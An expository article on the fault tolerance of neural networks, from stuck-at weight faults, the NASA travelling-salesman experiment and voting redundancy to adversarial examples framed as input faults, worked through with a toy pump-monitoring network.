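# Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks and Adversarial Examples: From Damaged Weights to Faulty Inputs

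## Neural networks, faults and adversarial examples

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, nearly identical units. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Neural networks recognise images, transcribe speech, control robots and write text. They can fail when the hardware that holds the weights breaks. Even when the hardware works perfectly, some inputs can cause a network to give a wrong answer, and people sometimes design inputs to do this.

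Since the 1980s, engineers have studied the fault tolerance of neural networks, or how well they work when parts of them fail. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a network, belongs mostly to machine learning security. In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) proposed joining the two subjects by treating an adversarial example as a fault that enters the network from outside.

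### One unit and a small network

Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the standard formula for a single unit, or neuron:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The unit multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the products, adds a constant b (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function f. McCulloch and Pitts devised the scheme as a model of a nerve cell. If f is a step function, the unit "fires" only when the weighted sum of its inputs is at least −b. Some engineers, including Piuri (2001) in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, subtract a threshold where Petersen and Zech add a bias, but the two forms are equivalent. A common choice of f today is the rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

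A feedforward network arranges such units in layers. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and nothing loops back. The activation function has to be nonlinear, because any number of layers of weighted sums is equivalent to a single layer. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps, each meant to reduce the mismatch between the network's outputs and the correct answers on a set of examples.

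A toy case makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose that a network watches a pump through two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and has to report either "normal" or "alarm". It has two units in the middle (the hidden layer) and a single sum at the end:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5)

s = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5

A positive s means "normal" and a negative s means "alarm". For the readings (1, 0.5), the hidden units give 1.5 and 0.5, so s = 1.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1 and the network outputs "normal". Suppose this output is correct.

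The sign of s decides the class. Its size is the margin, which is how far the sum can shift toward zero before the answer changes. A network with more than two classes usually computes one score per class and picks the highest. Its margin is the score of the right class minus the highest other score.

Multiplying the three numbers in the last line of the toy network (1, −2 and 0.5) by ten raises the margin for the same readings from 1 to 10, but does not change the network's answer to any input. A large margin therefore means little without the scale of the sums behind it. Petersen and Zech use the term "decision margin" for a different quantity, the distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. For the readings (1, 0.5) that distance is about 0.16, and the multiplication does not change it. Below, "margin" alone means the gap in scores.

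### Faults, errors and failures

Hardware faults still matter, even though modern components are very reliable, mainly because large machines contain so many of them. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) gives the example of the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer with 705,024 processor cores. Even if a single component runs for a million hours on average before it fails, a machine of that size will lose one about every hour and a half. Researchers are still interested in the problem, and the current version of *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a literature review, covers 220 articles from January 2019 to March 2024 on how deep networks behave under faults and how to harden them.

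*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never do. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. A fault can also be dormant, meaning it is present but has not yet produced any error.

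In the toy network, the readings (2, 0) make h₂ zero. If the second hidden unit were stuck at zero, the calculation would not change, so the fault is dormant for this input. For the readings (1, 0.5), the unit should output 0.5, so the same fault becomes active and the state of the network is wrong. The following cases all use these readings, for which the correct report is "normal".

| Fault | Output sum s | Report |
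|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | normal |
| Weight from x₂ to h₁ becomes 0 | 1.5 | normal |
| Weight from h₁ to the output becomes 0 | −0.5 | alarm |
| Weight from h₂ to the output becomes 0 | 2.0 | normal |
| Weight from h₂ to the output becomes −8 | −2.0 | alarm |
| Both weights to the output become 0 | 0.5 | normal |

All five faults caused errors, but only two caused failures. In the last row, both output weights are gone, so s is 0.5 whatever the sensors read, and the network will report "normal" even when the pump is failing. A right answer on one input is therefore poor evidence that a network has survived a fault, and a fair test needs many inputs.

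The two rows for the weight from h₂ also show that different faults in the same weight can have different effects. When that weight drops to zero, the margin grows, but when it jumps to −8, the network raises a false alarm. So it only makes sense to call a network fault tolerant if one specifies the faults. The stated list of faults used to test a network is called the fault model. Piuri's list for a single unit, for instance, has four entries: a wrong incoming signal, a wrong weight (or a wrong multiplication by it), a wrong sum and a wrong activation function.

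The most common fault in such lists is the stuck-at fault, in which a weight or a unit's output freezes at a fixed value. The name comes from digital electronics, where a broken line may stay at 0 or 1 whatever signal the circuit sends. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, adapted the idea to stored weights. A "loss of weight" fault sets the weight to zero, while a "saturated weight" fault drives it to an extreme, as might happen if the most significant bit of its memory register stuck at one. They tested both faults on CMAC networks, which were then popular for robot control, and found that spreading each response over more weights made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to saturated ones.

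The meanings of "fault" and "error" depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. In a modern chip, a single arithmetic unit handles many weights and signals. If it breaks, many values in several layers can go to zero at once, as *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) describes. A chip designer would call the broken unit the fault and the zeros errors, while someone who studies the network as the system would call the zeros faults and the resulting wrong sums errors. The second usage suits this subject better, so an internal fault here means a fault in the network itself, such as a lost weight, a stuck unit or a flipped memory bit.

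### Surviving damage and repairing it

Avižienis and colleagues define fault tolerance as avoiding failures in the presence of faults. This sounds like an all-or-nothing standard, which may be right for a voting machine or a bank ledger, but a less strict one suits neural networks. Kulakov and colleagues distinguish fault tolerance, where the system keeps working properly, from graceful degradation, where its accuracy falls in a controlled way as the faults become more severe.

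To test whether a network degrades gracefully, researchers inject faults by setting randomly chosen weights to zero, then measure the accuracy and repeat with more weights. This produces a curve of performance against damage. If one network's accuracy falls from 95% to 92% to 88% as the damage grows, while another's stays at 95% and then drops to 50%, the first degrades gracefully. But the first is less accurate until the second collapses, so graceful degradation is not the same as good performance under light damage. Its advantage is that the gradual decline gives warning. Kulakov and colleagues note that a system can absorb a limited number of faults and then collapse past some threshold. They also caution against predicting the effect of many faults by adding up the effects of single ones, because the faults interact.

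Carter and colleagues use "operational fault tolerance" for tolerance of faults that occur after a network has been trained on sound hardware, and "learning fault tolerance" for tolerance of faults present during training. In the sense that matters most for a system already in service, operational fault tolerance means that the damaged network still works without retraining or repair.

Another remedy is to retrain the damaged network. Suppose the toy network has lost the weight from h₁ to the output and now raises a false alarm at (1, 0.5). Retraining could raise the final constant from 0.5 to 2, which brings s back to 1 for those readings. But it also raises s by 1.5 for every other pair of readings, including some that ought to set off the alarm. Larger networks have more weights to adjust, but when Piuri retrained damaged networks, the effect of the faults shrank without disappearing.

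Even when retraining works, it is little evidence that the network itself tolerates faults, because somebody has to notice the fault, find suitable training examples and retrain the network. Avižienis and colleagues would class this as maintenance, which differs from fault tolerance in that it involves an outside agent, such as a repairman or a remote reload of the software. They add, correctly, that the repairman can be counted as part of a larger fault-tolerant system, but people who called neural networks fault tolerant meant the network without an engineer.

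### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

If the readings change from (1, 0.5) to (0.88, 0.66) while every weight in the toy network stays the same, the hidden units give 1.1 and 0.94, and s comes to 1.1 − 1.88 + 0.5 = −0.28. The network then outputs "alarm", although no part of it is faulty.

A disturbance of this sort is an input fault, meaning that the network is intact but its input is wrong, whether by accident or by design. Galloway and colleagues use "fault" in this wide sense, though Carter and colleagues had explicitly refused to. A drifting sensor or electrical noise could cause the change by accident. If someone altered the readings to trigger the alarm while the pump was running normally, the altered readings would be an adversarial example.

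Petersen and Zech define adversarial examples precisely for two classes. They compare the trained classifier with a "ground truth", which represents how a human would label each input and can also label an input as irrelevant. An input x′ is an adversarial example to x with perturbation δ if the distance between x and x′ is at most δ, the ground truth puts both in the same relevant class, and the classifier labels x correctly and x′ incorrectly.

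The middle condition rules out changes that alter the correct answer. If someone retouches a photograph of a panda until it shows a wombat, a classifier that answers "wombat" has made no mistake. The last condition separates adversarial examples from ordinary errors, because a picture that the classifier got wrong from the start cannot serve as the x. The definition doesn't require intent, so a random smudge that met the three conditions would qualify. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, does refer to an attacker in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where it defines adversarial examples as modified samples that resemble the originals, by some measure of distance, but change the model's predictions to suit the attacker. In practice, researchers nearly always mean inputs that someone searched for, and the search makes them much more damaging than noise of the same size.

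Calling changes "the same size" requires a way to measure them, usually a norm, which assigns a single length to a list of numbers. The change to the pump readings was (−0.12, 0.16). Its L2 norm, or straight-line length, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(0.0144 + 0.0256) = 0.2. Its L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest entry ignoring sign, 0.16. Researchers usually choose one norm, set a limit ε (epsilon), and consider every input within that distance of the original. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls this region a norm ball.

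The L2 and L∞ norms of a change are close when the input has only two numbers, but they can differ greatly when the input is an image. If every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image changes by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the L∞ norm of the change is 0.01 and the L2 norm is 1. If only one pixel changes, from black to white, the L2 norm is again 1, but the L∞ norm is also 1, a hundred times larger than before. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains, a limit on the L∞ norm caps the change to each pixel but lets an attacker alter all of them up to the cap. A limit on the L2 norm caps the overall size of the change, which an attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many.

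Neither norm tracks human vision very well. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of its pixel values, though few people would notice. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede that no distance measure perfectly matches what people perceive as similar, but they use the standard norms anyway, largely because earlier attacks and defences had used them. This is a reasonable way to keep results comparable, but it makes a claim of robustness "up to ε" depend on the chosen norm, much as a claim of fault tolerance depends on the fault model.

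The pump network has now raised two false alarms, one because it lost a weight and the other because its readings had changed. The first raises the question of how a network behaves when part of it breaks, and the second of how an intact network behaves when its input is wrong.

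## Why neural networks were expected to survive damage

By the late 1980s, many engineers believed that a neural network would keep working after losing some of its parts, even if nobody had designed it to. Segee (1992), in *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, quotes a typical statement from 1991: "Neural networks are extremely fault tolerant and degrade gracefully." Segee replied that this was simply not true, but the belief had respectable origins, and at least one large experiment seemed to confirm it.

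### Reliable machines and the brain

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956), John von Neumann studied how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. He thought designers should treat error as an essential part of the process, as important as the intended logic. His "neurons" were simple on-off components, and he warned that they resembled animal neurons only superficially and might equally well have been called relays.

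One of his tools was the majority organ, a component whose output follows the majority of its inputs. Another was multiplexing, in which a bundle of lines carries each signal. In *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise the result as showing that a designer who adds enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. But the result concerns redundancy added on purpose, so it gives no reason to expect the same of a network that nobody designed to be redundant.

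Von Neumann did not think he had explained the brain either. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch recalls that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because he could reach acceptable reliability only by assuming better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

Much of the later optimism about neural networks' fault tolerance rested on the fact that brains survive a good deal of damage. As Segee explains, brain cells die throughout life without noticeably impairing a person's ability to walk or understand speech, and even a severe injury often weakens an ability without abolishing it. Since artificial networks imitate biological ones, the reasoning goes, they should be equally robust. But an artificial network copies only a few features of the brain, and those may not be the ones that make the brain robust. A brain also keeps learning after an injury, which a network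 with fixed weights cannot do.

### Distributed representation and lesion studies

Distributed representation was a possible mechanism for surviving damage. If a network stores each fact in a single unit, the fact is lost when that unit fails. If the network spreads each fact over many units, and uses each unit for many facts, then losing one unit should make every fact slightly less clear without destroying any. Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks*, a report for the US Air Force, compare this kind of memory to a hologram. They make their expectation of such tolerance conditional on the representation being truly distributed.

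That condition may fail even in a network with many units. Segee points out that a few units sometimes contribute most of the output. Two units may also contribute large, opposite values that cancel out, so losing either one changes the output a lot.

Researchers had already begun to damage networks on purpose, though *Fault-Tolerance of a Neural Network Solving the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Protzel, Palumbo and Arras, 1989) lists only four earlier studies. Anderson had removed connections from a model of memory in 1983. Hutchinson and Koch had randomly altered the weights of a network of resistors and found it robust. Two other groups had done the same to the Boltzmann machine, an early network with random units, and to NETtalk, a network that learned to read aloud. But they reported on relearning and recovery after the damage, which is repair rather than operational fault tolerance.

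Psychologists used damaged networks for a different purpose, to study human disorders. Galloway and colleagues cite work from 1991 in which Hinton and Shallice "lesioned" an attractor network (one that settles into a stable state) to investigate acquired dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. The damaged network had to make mistakes so that researchers could compare them with those of patients. Such studies therefore fit the idea that damage makes a network perform worse without stopping it from working, but they were never meant to show that a damaged network is safe to rely on.

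### Tolerance without spare parts

Engineers found the idea attractive because conventional systems need extra hardware, software or time to tolerate faults, as Protzel and colleagues explain. Without these additions, such a system is simpler and works just as well until something breaks. The researchers believed that neural networks were different, because their fault tolerance seemed inseparable from the way they worked.

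Chip designers hoped that neural networks would tolerate manufacturing defects. May and Hammerstrom (1988), in *Fault Simulation of a Wafer-Scale Integrated Neural Network*, wanted to build a network on a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers normally cut into separate chips. Every wafer has defects. Manufacturers can throw away defective chips, but a device that occupies the whole wafer has to work despite its defects. Other designers had added spare cells and extra wiring for this, which made their devices more expensive than ordinary chips. May and Hammerstrom expected neural networks to need less spare hardware because they were "inherently fault tolerant".

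They took that premise for granted and built a simulator to find out how much spare hardware the network would still need. They also noticed that a single defect could remove several units at once, because their design saved wiring by running those units on one physical processor.

Troudet and Merrill (1992), in *Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Neurocontrol Architectures*, studied a network for controlling the pitch rate and airspeed of a fighter aircraft. They expected the network to run very fast on analog chips, which represent weights as physical quantities such as stored charge, because all the weights in a layer could work at the same time. This parallelism could also make the chip inherently fault tolerant, since the other weights would keep working if one failed. But they warned that a single failure could spread to the whole output, because each layer mixes the signals from the one before.

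### The NASA travelling salesman experiment

The most striking early evidence for inherent fault tolerance came from Protzel and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center. They tested a network on the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start.

Protzel and colleagues used a design that Hopfield and Tank had published in 1985. It is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another until their outputs settle. For n cities it has n² units, arranged in a grid with a row for each city and a column for each position in the tour. If the unit in row C and column 4 settles at 1, city C is the fourth stop. A valid tour has exactly one unit at 1 in every row and column. The original equations produced a valid tour in only 15% of runs with 10 cities and 2% with 30, so Protzel's team added a term that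 penalised extra active units. The modified network failed only once in 300 runs on problems of 10, 20 and 30 cities.

They scored each tour on a scale where 1 is the length of the best tour a good conventional algorithm had found and 0 is the average length of random tours. Without faults, the network averaged between 0.81 and 0.84 on the three problem sizes.

They then froze the outputs of randomly chosen units at either 0 or 1. For each problem size, they used five city layouts and five random starting states per layout, with up to 7 simultaneous faults for 10 cities, 11 for 20 and 13 for 30. Only three of the more than 4,000 simulations ended in an invalid tour.

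Stuck-at-0 faults had almost no effect on tour quality and sometimes improved it. Stuck-at-1 faults did more harm, but a few still had little effect. The results surprised Protzel and colleagues so much that they used a second simulator to rule out a serious software error.

They thought the explanation was probably redundancy in how the grid represents a tour. A closed tour can start at any of its n cities and run in either direction, so the grid can represent the same tour in 2n ways. Only two of these versions, one for each direction, put a given city in a given position, so a stuck-at-0 fault rules out only two versions of any tour. In the 30-city network, 13 such faults rule out at most 26 of the 60 versions of the best tour, leaving at least 34. The same calculation for the smaller networks shows that no tour became impossible in any of the stuck-at-0 tests.

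A single stuck-at-1 fault does not rule out any tour either, because one can always choose the starting point so that the right city falls in the forced position. Two or more of these faults restrict the choice because they fix how many stops apart certain cities must be. One such fault for every city would dictate the whole tour. On some 10-city layouts, seven stuck-at-1 faults were enough to show this effect.

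The network did have a great deal of redundancy, but it came from the way Hopfield and Tank had encoded one particular problem, not from any effort to guard against faults. A network that recognises faces or steers an aircraft may not have similar redundancy, and Protzel and colleagues said they would need other problems to draw more general conclusions.

Protzel and colleagues also never placed two faults in the same row or column. Two stuck-at-1 faults in one row would put the same city in two positions, and two in one column would put two cities in the same position, so no valid tour would be possible. They state this exclusion and call such pairs the network's only dominant failure mode. Two faults placed at random in the 10-city grid would share a row or column about 18% of the time, and 13 random faults in the 30-city grid would all avoid sharing one only about 1 time in 400. The count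 of three invalid tours is therefore weak evidence of how often random stuck-at-1 faults would disable the network. The finding about stuck-at-0 faults is more reliable, because the number of surviving versions does not depend on where the faults are.

Protzel and colleagues then wrote a NASA technical paper, *Fault tolerance of artificial neural networks with applications in critical systems* (1992), and a journal article, *Performance and fault-tolerance of neural networks for optimization* (1993). In the article they added the assignment problem and gave a network the critical job of allocating tasks in a distributed computer while the system reconfigured itself. The job suited the method because, like the assignment problem, it involves matching items to places. They studied the effects of faults in large-scale simulations and discussed the "potential benefits" of giving such a task to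 a fault-tolerant network.

### Early doubts

Doubts appeared at about the same time. Carter, who later tested the effects of lost and saturated weights separately in robot-control networks, published a paper in 1988 on the "illusion" of fault tolerance in neural networks. Segee cites it for the point that any fault in a network will affect its output. On that view, an engineer can at best hope that the output will change only slightly.

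In 1989, *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* examined the effects of manufacturing faults in Hopfield memories. These networks are closely related to the one in the NASA experiment, but they store patterns and, when given a noisy or partial pattern, settle to the nearest stored one. The study concluded that neural computing structures "are not by definition fault tolerant". The damage a memory tolerated depended heavily on the assumed faults and on the information stored in it, which is hard to reconcile with tolerance being an inherent property of this kind of network.

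Mehrotra and colleagues found that some well-known published networks could not survive the loss of even one unit. One was an encoder-decoder network, which passes its input through a narrow hidden layer and then reconstructs it. They conceded that this was an extreme case, since its designers had used as few units as possible. But it shows that a simple network with no fault tolerance can do a useful task, which Protzel and colleagues had thought impossible. Another network, with six inputs and two hidden units, checked whether a string of symbols read the same in both directions. Losing one unit was catastrophic, even after Mehrotra and colleagues added hidden units and trained the larger network in the usual way.

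Other studies also cast doubt on the idea that extra units would help by themselves. In *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, Emmerson and Damper (1993) saw some graceful degradation in a pattern-recognition task, but their hypothesis that more hidden units would make networks significantly more tolerant "proved incorrect". *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning*, a study of character recognition, concluded that networks become fault tolerant only with a suitable learning scheme.

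Both sides could find support in Troudet and Merrill's neural network aircraft controller. They simulated the loss of every weight and every neuron, one at a time. Most losses made little difference, and performance declined gracefully when they removed up to four of the less important connections to one output neuron. But losing any one of five particular neurons, out of the 20 in the two hidden layers, made the simulated aircraft's responses unstable. An average over all single faults would have made the controller look fairly safe. They achieved satisfactory fault tolerance only by retraining the damaged network.

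### Whether fault tolerance led to critical use

In 2018 Galloway and colleagues wrote that fault tolerance "originally motivated the use of neural networks in performance- and safety-critical settings". They gave no reference for this statement, but elsewhere in the paper they cite the 1993 article by Protzel and colleagues in connection with safety-critical systems.

Fault tolerance was one reason some engineers used neural networks. May and Hammerstrom counted on it to make large chips affordable, and Protzel and colleagues saw it as a possible advantage for critical tasks. But engineers had other motives that were at least as important. Segee says that people modelled artificial networks on biological ones because biological systems can solve very hard problems, such as recognising speech or controlling limbs. Piuri says that networks appealed to people working on critical applications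 because explicit algorithms are difficult to write for some complex problems. Troudet and Merrill put processing speed first, and they needed fault tolerance partly because the weights on an analog chip can drift or fail as charge leaks away.

There was also a research programme on fault tolerance. Besides the work at two NASA centres, the Air Force's Rome Laboratory funded the study by Mehrotra and colleagues. In an MIT aeronautics thesis, *Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Dzwonczyk (1991) calculated the probability that failed weights would cause a wrong classification. Yet not all of these researchers assumed that networks were already tolerant. Mehrotra and colleagues argued that research was urgent because networks were about to enter critical applications, where relying on unproven tolerance could be disastrous. They treated critical use as the reason to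 study fault tolerance, the reverse of the order in the 2018 sentence.

There is much less evidence of actual deployment. Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, written no earlier than 2002, mentions uses in medicine, industrial control and defence, but says that the role of networks in safety-critical applications, "if any", was typically advisory. Nobody had produced a convincing argument that the networks were safe, mainly because engineers could not analyse what a trained network would do. The paper's proposed safety criteria include correct and predictable behaviour, tolerance of faulty inputs and no hazardous outputs, but do not mention damaged weights or units. They probably would have if tolerance of internal damage had been the main reason for using networks already in critical service.

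Dias, Borralho and colleagues (2010) report in *FTSET* that researchers discussed built-in fault tolerance until 1994 and then mostly ignored it. Interest returned because of the "possibility" of using networks in space missions and in medical applications of nano-electronics. The word "possibility" suggests that these uses still lay ahead.

None of these works identifies a critical system in service whose designers chose a neural network because it would survive damage. Such a system may have existed, since military and aerospace companies do not publish everything they build. But without an example, the claim that engineers used neural networks in safety-critical settings for their fault tolerance is unsupported. It is safer to say that the hope of fault tolerance was one of several reasons engineers studied networks for such settings.

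## What extra units and voting can repair

If a trained network does not tolerate faults, an engineer can add spare parts. The standard method is to build three copies of the network and accept any answer that at least two give. Another method is to copy only the hidden units. Because a network's units add up many contributions, the sound copies might outweigh a damaged one without a vote. Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, calculated how many copies this takes, and it is often more than the three used in voting.

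### Three copies and a vote

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) runs three copies of a module and takes a majority vote of their outputs. The voter is what von Neumann called a majority organ. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed TMR for computers in space and in some military systems, where nobody could make repairs during operation.

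Suppose that each module works throughout a mission with probability R, and that the voter never fails. The trio gives the right output if all three modules work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3R²(1 − R). Adding these gives

reliability of the trio = 3R² − 2R³

If R is 0.99, the trio's reliability is 0.9997, so the chance of failure drops from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. If R is 0.5, the trio is no better than a single module. If R is below 0.5, the trio is worse, because the copies that fail usually outvote the ones that work.

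Tripling a whole computer can make it less reliable on a long mission. A computer with a constant failure rate has only a 37% chance of running for as long as its mean time to failure, and tripling it lowers that chance to 31%. Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed dividing the computer into small modules, tripling each one and voting between them. With perfect voters, using 60 modules would raise the chance to 95%.

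Real voters also fail. If the voting circuitry for each module has a reliability of 0.999, the computer needs 67 modules to reach a reliability of 0.95 and becomes 3.2 times its original size. Dividing it into more modules raises its reliability up to about 1,000 modules, where reliability peaks at 0.988 and the computer is six times its original size. Beyond that, failures in the added voters outweigh the benefit of dividing further.

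In a neural network, the module could be the whole network, a layer or a single weight. Mehrotra and colleagues considered the extreme case, which uses several copies of every unit and connection and takes a majority vote among them. They called the resources this needs "painfully large" and objected that it makes no use of any fault tolerance the network already has.

### Letting the sum outweigh the fault

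Phatak and Koren tried to use that tolerance. They assumed that any single weight may freeze at 0, +W or −W after training, where W is the largest magnitude a weight can have, and that the network is not retrained afterwards. Freezing at 0 is equivalent to losing the weight. The two extremes cover saturation, including saturation with the wrong sign, which is usually the most harmful case.

Their procedure starts with a trained network and copies its hidden units until there are g identical groups. Each copy keeps the incoming and outgoing weights of the original. Every output unit therefore receives each contribution g times, and the designer multiplies its bias by g to match. The new sum is g times the old one, so its sign is the same and the network's decisions do not change. With two groups, for example, the pump network's sum for the readings (1, 0.5) rises from 1 to 2, and the network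 still reports "normal". If a weight in one group fails, the other g − 1 groups still move the sum toward the correct sign.

Copying the hidden units does not protect the enlarged bias if a single memory location holds it. If that bias is lost, the total has the same sign as the original network's sum without its bias, however many groups there are. A designer can avoid this by storing g separate biases, one for each group. The calculations below count each group's share of the bias as part of its contribution.

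### Why two groups are too few

A connection into an output unit is essential if losing it changes the network's answer to at least one input that the network previously got right. Phatak and Koren proved that a network with even one essential connection needs at least three groups to survive every possible single fault in their model. This holds for any task and any activation function in the hidden units.

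To prove this, take an input for which the correct sum s is positive, and let c be the essential connection's contribution to it. Without that connection, the sum is s − c. Since losing the connection changes the answer, s − c is zero or negative, so c is at least as large as s.

Now suppose the weight freezes at the opposite extreme. W is at least as large as the original weight, so the connection contributes −c or less. The damaged group's sum is then at most s − 2c, which is at most −s. A second, undamaged group contributes only +s, so the total is at most zero and no longer gives the right answer. If the correct sum is negative, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

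In the pump network, the connection from h₁ to the output is essential because it contributes 1.5 to a sum of 1, and without it the sum is −0.5. If its weight instead changes from 1 to −1, the sum in that group becomes −2. Adding an undamaged group raises the total to −1, and adding a third group raises it to zero, which is still not positive. So three groups are necessary but may not be sufficient.

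Tchernev, Mulvaney and Phatak's *Perfect Fault Tolerance of the n-k-n Network* (2005) later replaced this general minimum with exact lower bounds for two kinds of encoder-decoder network. Mehrotra's team had found that this design could not survive the loss of one unit. The bounds depend on n, the number of inputs, so a designer cannot settle on three groups without looking at the particular network.

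### The mean and the median

Suppose that in one group of the pump network, the weight from x₂ to h₂ jumps from 2 to 7.5, the largest value the hardware can hold. For the readings (1, 0.5), h₂ then outputs 3.25 instead of 0.5. Its group contributes 1.5 − 6.5 + 0.5 = −4.5, while each undamaged group still contributes 1.

| Groups, one of them damaged | Total | Report from the sum | Report from a majority vote |
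|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.5 | alarm | normal |
| 5 | −0.5 | alarm | normal |
| 6 | 0.5 | normal | normal |

Summation needs six groups to overcome this fault, but voting needs only three, because each copy first makes its own decision and the damaged one contributes only one vote for "alarm".

If each sound group contributes s and the damaged one contributes −d, the total over g groups has the right sign only if (g − 1)s is greater than d. The number of groups needed therefore depends on how large the damage is compared with the margin. If the weight from h₁ to the output froze at −7.5, the damaged group would contribute −11.75, and summation would need 13 groups, while a vote would still need three.

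An output unit that adds up the g groups in effect decides by the sign of their mean, because dividing the total by g does not change its sign. A majority vote among an odd number of copies decides by the sign of their median, the middle value in order of size. The mean of −4.5, 1 and 1 is about −0.83, but their median is 1. If the bad value were −4,500, the mean would be far lower and the median would still be 1.

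Complete tolerance also has to hold for every input the network normally gets right, including those it gets right only narrowly. For these inputs, s may be close to zero while d remains large, so summation could need very many groups. Voting avoids this problem because a sound copy's vote counts fully even if its margin is tiny.

Summation has the advantage of needing no voter or extra output units. It also works well when many weights drift slightly in different directions, because the small errors tend to cancel. If two copies out of three drift just past the decision point and the third stays well on the right side, the mean may be right when the vote is wrong. Voting also becomes less simple with more than two classes, since three damaged or drifting copies could produce three different answers. But the median is much safer when one copy has one large fault, the case Phatak and Koren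 studied.

Redundancy can handle even worse faults if the designer plans for them. *A Note on the Complexity of Reliability in Neural Networks* (Berman, Parberry and Schnitger, 1992) proves that a network of discrete units can tolerate faults that occur at random but may have malicious effects, if its number of units grows from n to roughly n log n. The computation then takes longer only by a constant factor, but each unit may need many more incoming connections, which are expensive on a chip.

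### Complete and partial fault tolerance

Phatak and Koren distinguished complete fault tolerance, where no single fault in the model causes a wrong output, from partial fault tolerance, the fraction of outputs that stay correct, averaged over the faults. Their benchmark results differ greatly under the two standards.

Small logical tasks, including encoders and XOR (outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), needed three or four groups for complete tolerance. On Sonar, a task of distinguishing the echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks, the network scored above 99% for partial tolerance with no added redundancy, but it was still not completely tolerant after six extra replications (seven groups in all). NETtalk, the network that learned to read aloud, scored about 99.4% in a test of 1% of its connections.

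The first group of extra units improved partial tolerance the most, and later groups improved it less. For complete tolerance, Phatak and Koren concluded that conventional triplication with a majority vote was best for most networks. Their work therefore supports the idea that ordinary networks absorb most single faults, but not the stronger idea that a network's built-in summation can replace a voter.

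The partial score is an average over outputs, input patterns and faults, so it can hide a fault that always causes a failure. A network with 1,000 weights has 3,000 possible single faults in this model. If one of them makes every output wrong for every input and the others do no harm, the score is still 2,999 out of 3,000, or 99.97%. An average would also have hidden the critical neurons in Troudet and Merrill's aircraft controller.

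An error rate averaged over outputs also doesn't show how many patterns contain a mistake. The original NETtalk used 26 output units together to specify a speech sound, so an error rate of 0.6% means an average of about 0.16 wrong outputs per pattern. Almost 16% of the patterns would contain a mistake if no pattern had more than one wrong output, but only 0.6% would if all 26 outputs were wrong together. A listener could probably tell these two cases apart.

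Testing a random 1% of the connections is a reasonable way to estimate an average, and on smaller networks Phatak and Koren found that random samples gave nearly the same scores as exhaustive tests. But a 1% sample is likely to miss the few connections whose failure would be catastrophic. If a large network has ten such connections, the sample will miss all ten about 90% of the time.

Mehrotra and colleagues raised a similar objection to a theoretical result about associative memories. Venkatesh had shown that, on average, such memories lose capacity gradually as connections fail at random, provided each unit keeps enough connections. Mehrotra's team pointed out that many failures around one crucial unit could do serious damage without contradicting the theorem.

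### Spare units and copied units

Phatak and Koren added units by copying ones that already worked. A designer could instead train a larger network from the start and hope that training spreads the computation over the extra units. The evidence for this is mixed, even within one research team's results.

In *Relations between fault tolerance and internal representations for multi-layer perceptrons*, Emmerson and Damper (1992) found that resistance to damage increased with the number of hidden units, but warned that this result was sensitive to how they measured performance. In a 1993 study, they found no significant improvement and even suggested "a liability to having excess hidden units". Both studies used a representative pattern-recognition task, so the conflicting results are a good reason not to treat the number of hidden units as a measure of fault tolerance.

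A hidden layer did seem to help in itself. In 1993, Emmerson and Damper found that a network without one was considerably less fault-tolerant than any of the networks with one, including a network that had fewer adjustable weights. They again cautioned about their performance measure. Ordinary training had not made good use of excess hidden units, but a simple technique they called augmentation used them to improve fault tolerance.

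One likely reason is that ordinary training rewards correct outputs from an undamaged network. It gives no extra reward for having two units that can replace each other instead of two that are both indispensable. Copying at least gives every unit a duplicate, although the previous calculations show that a duplicate may not be enough.

In *Synthesis of fault tolerant neural networks*, Phatak and Tchernev (2002) directly compared copying with training. They fixed the final size of the network and varied the size of the "seed" network they copied to reach it. With 24 hidden units, for instance, a designer could make twelve copies of a two-unit seed, make four copies of a six-unit seed, or train all 24 units together with a method meant to improve fault tolerance.

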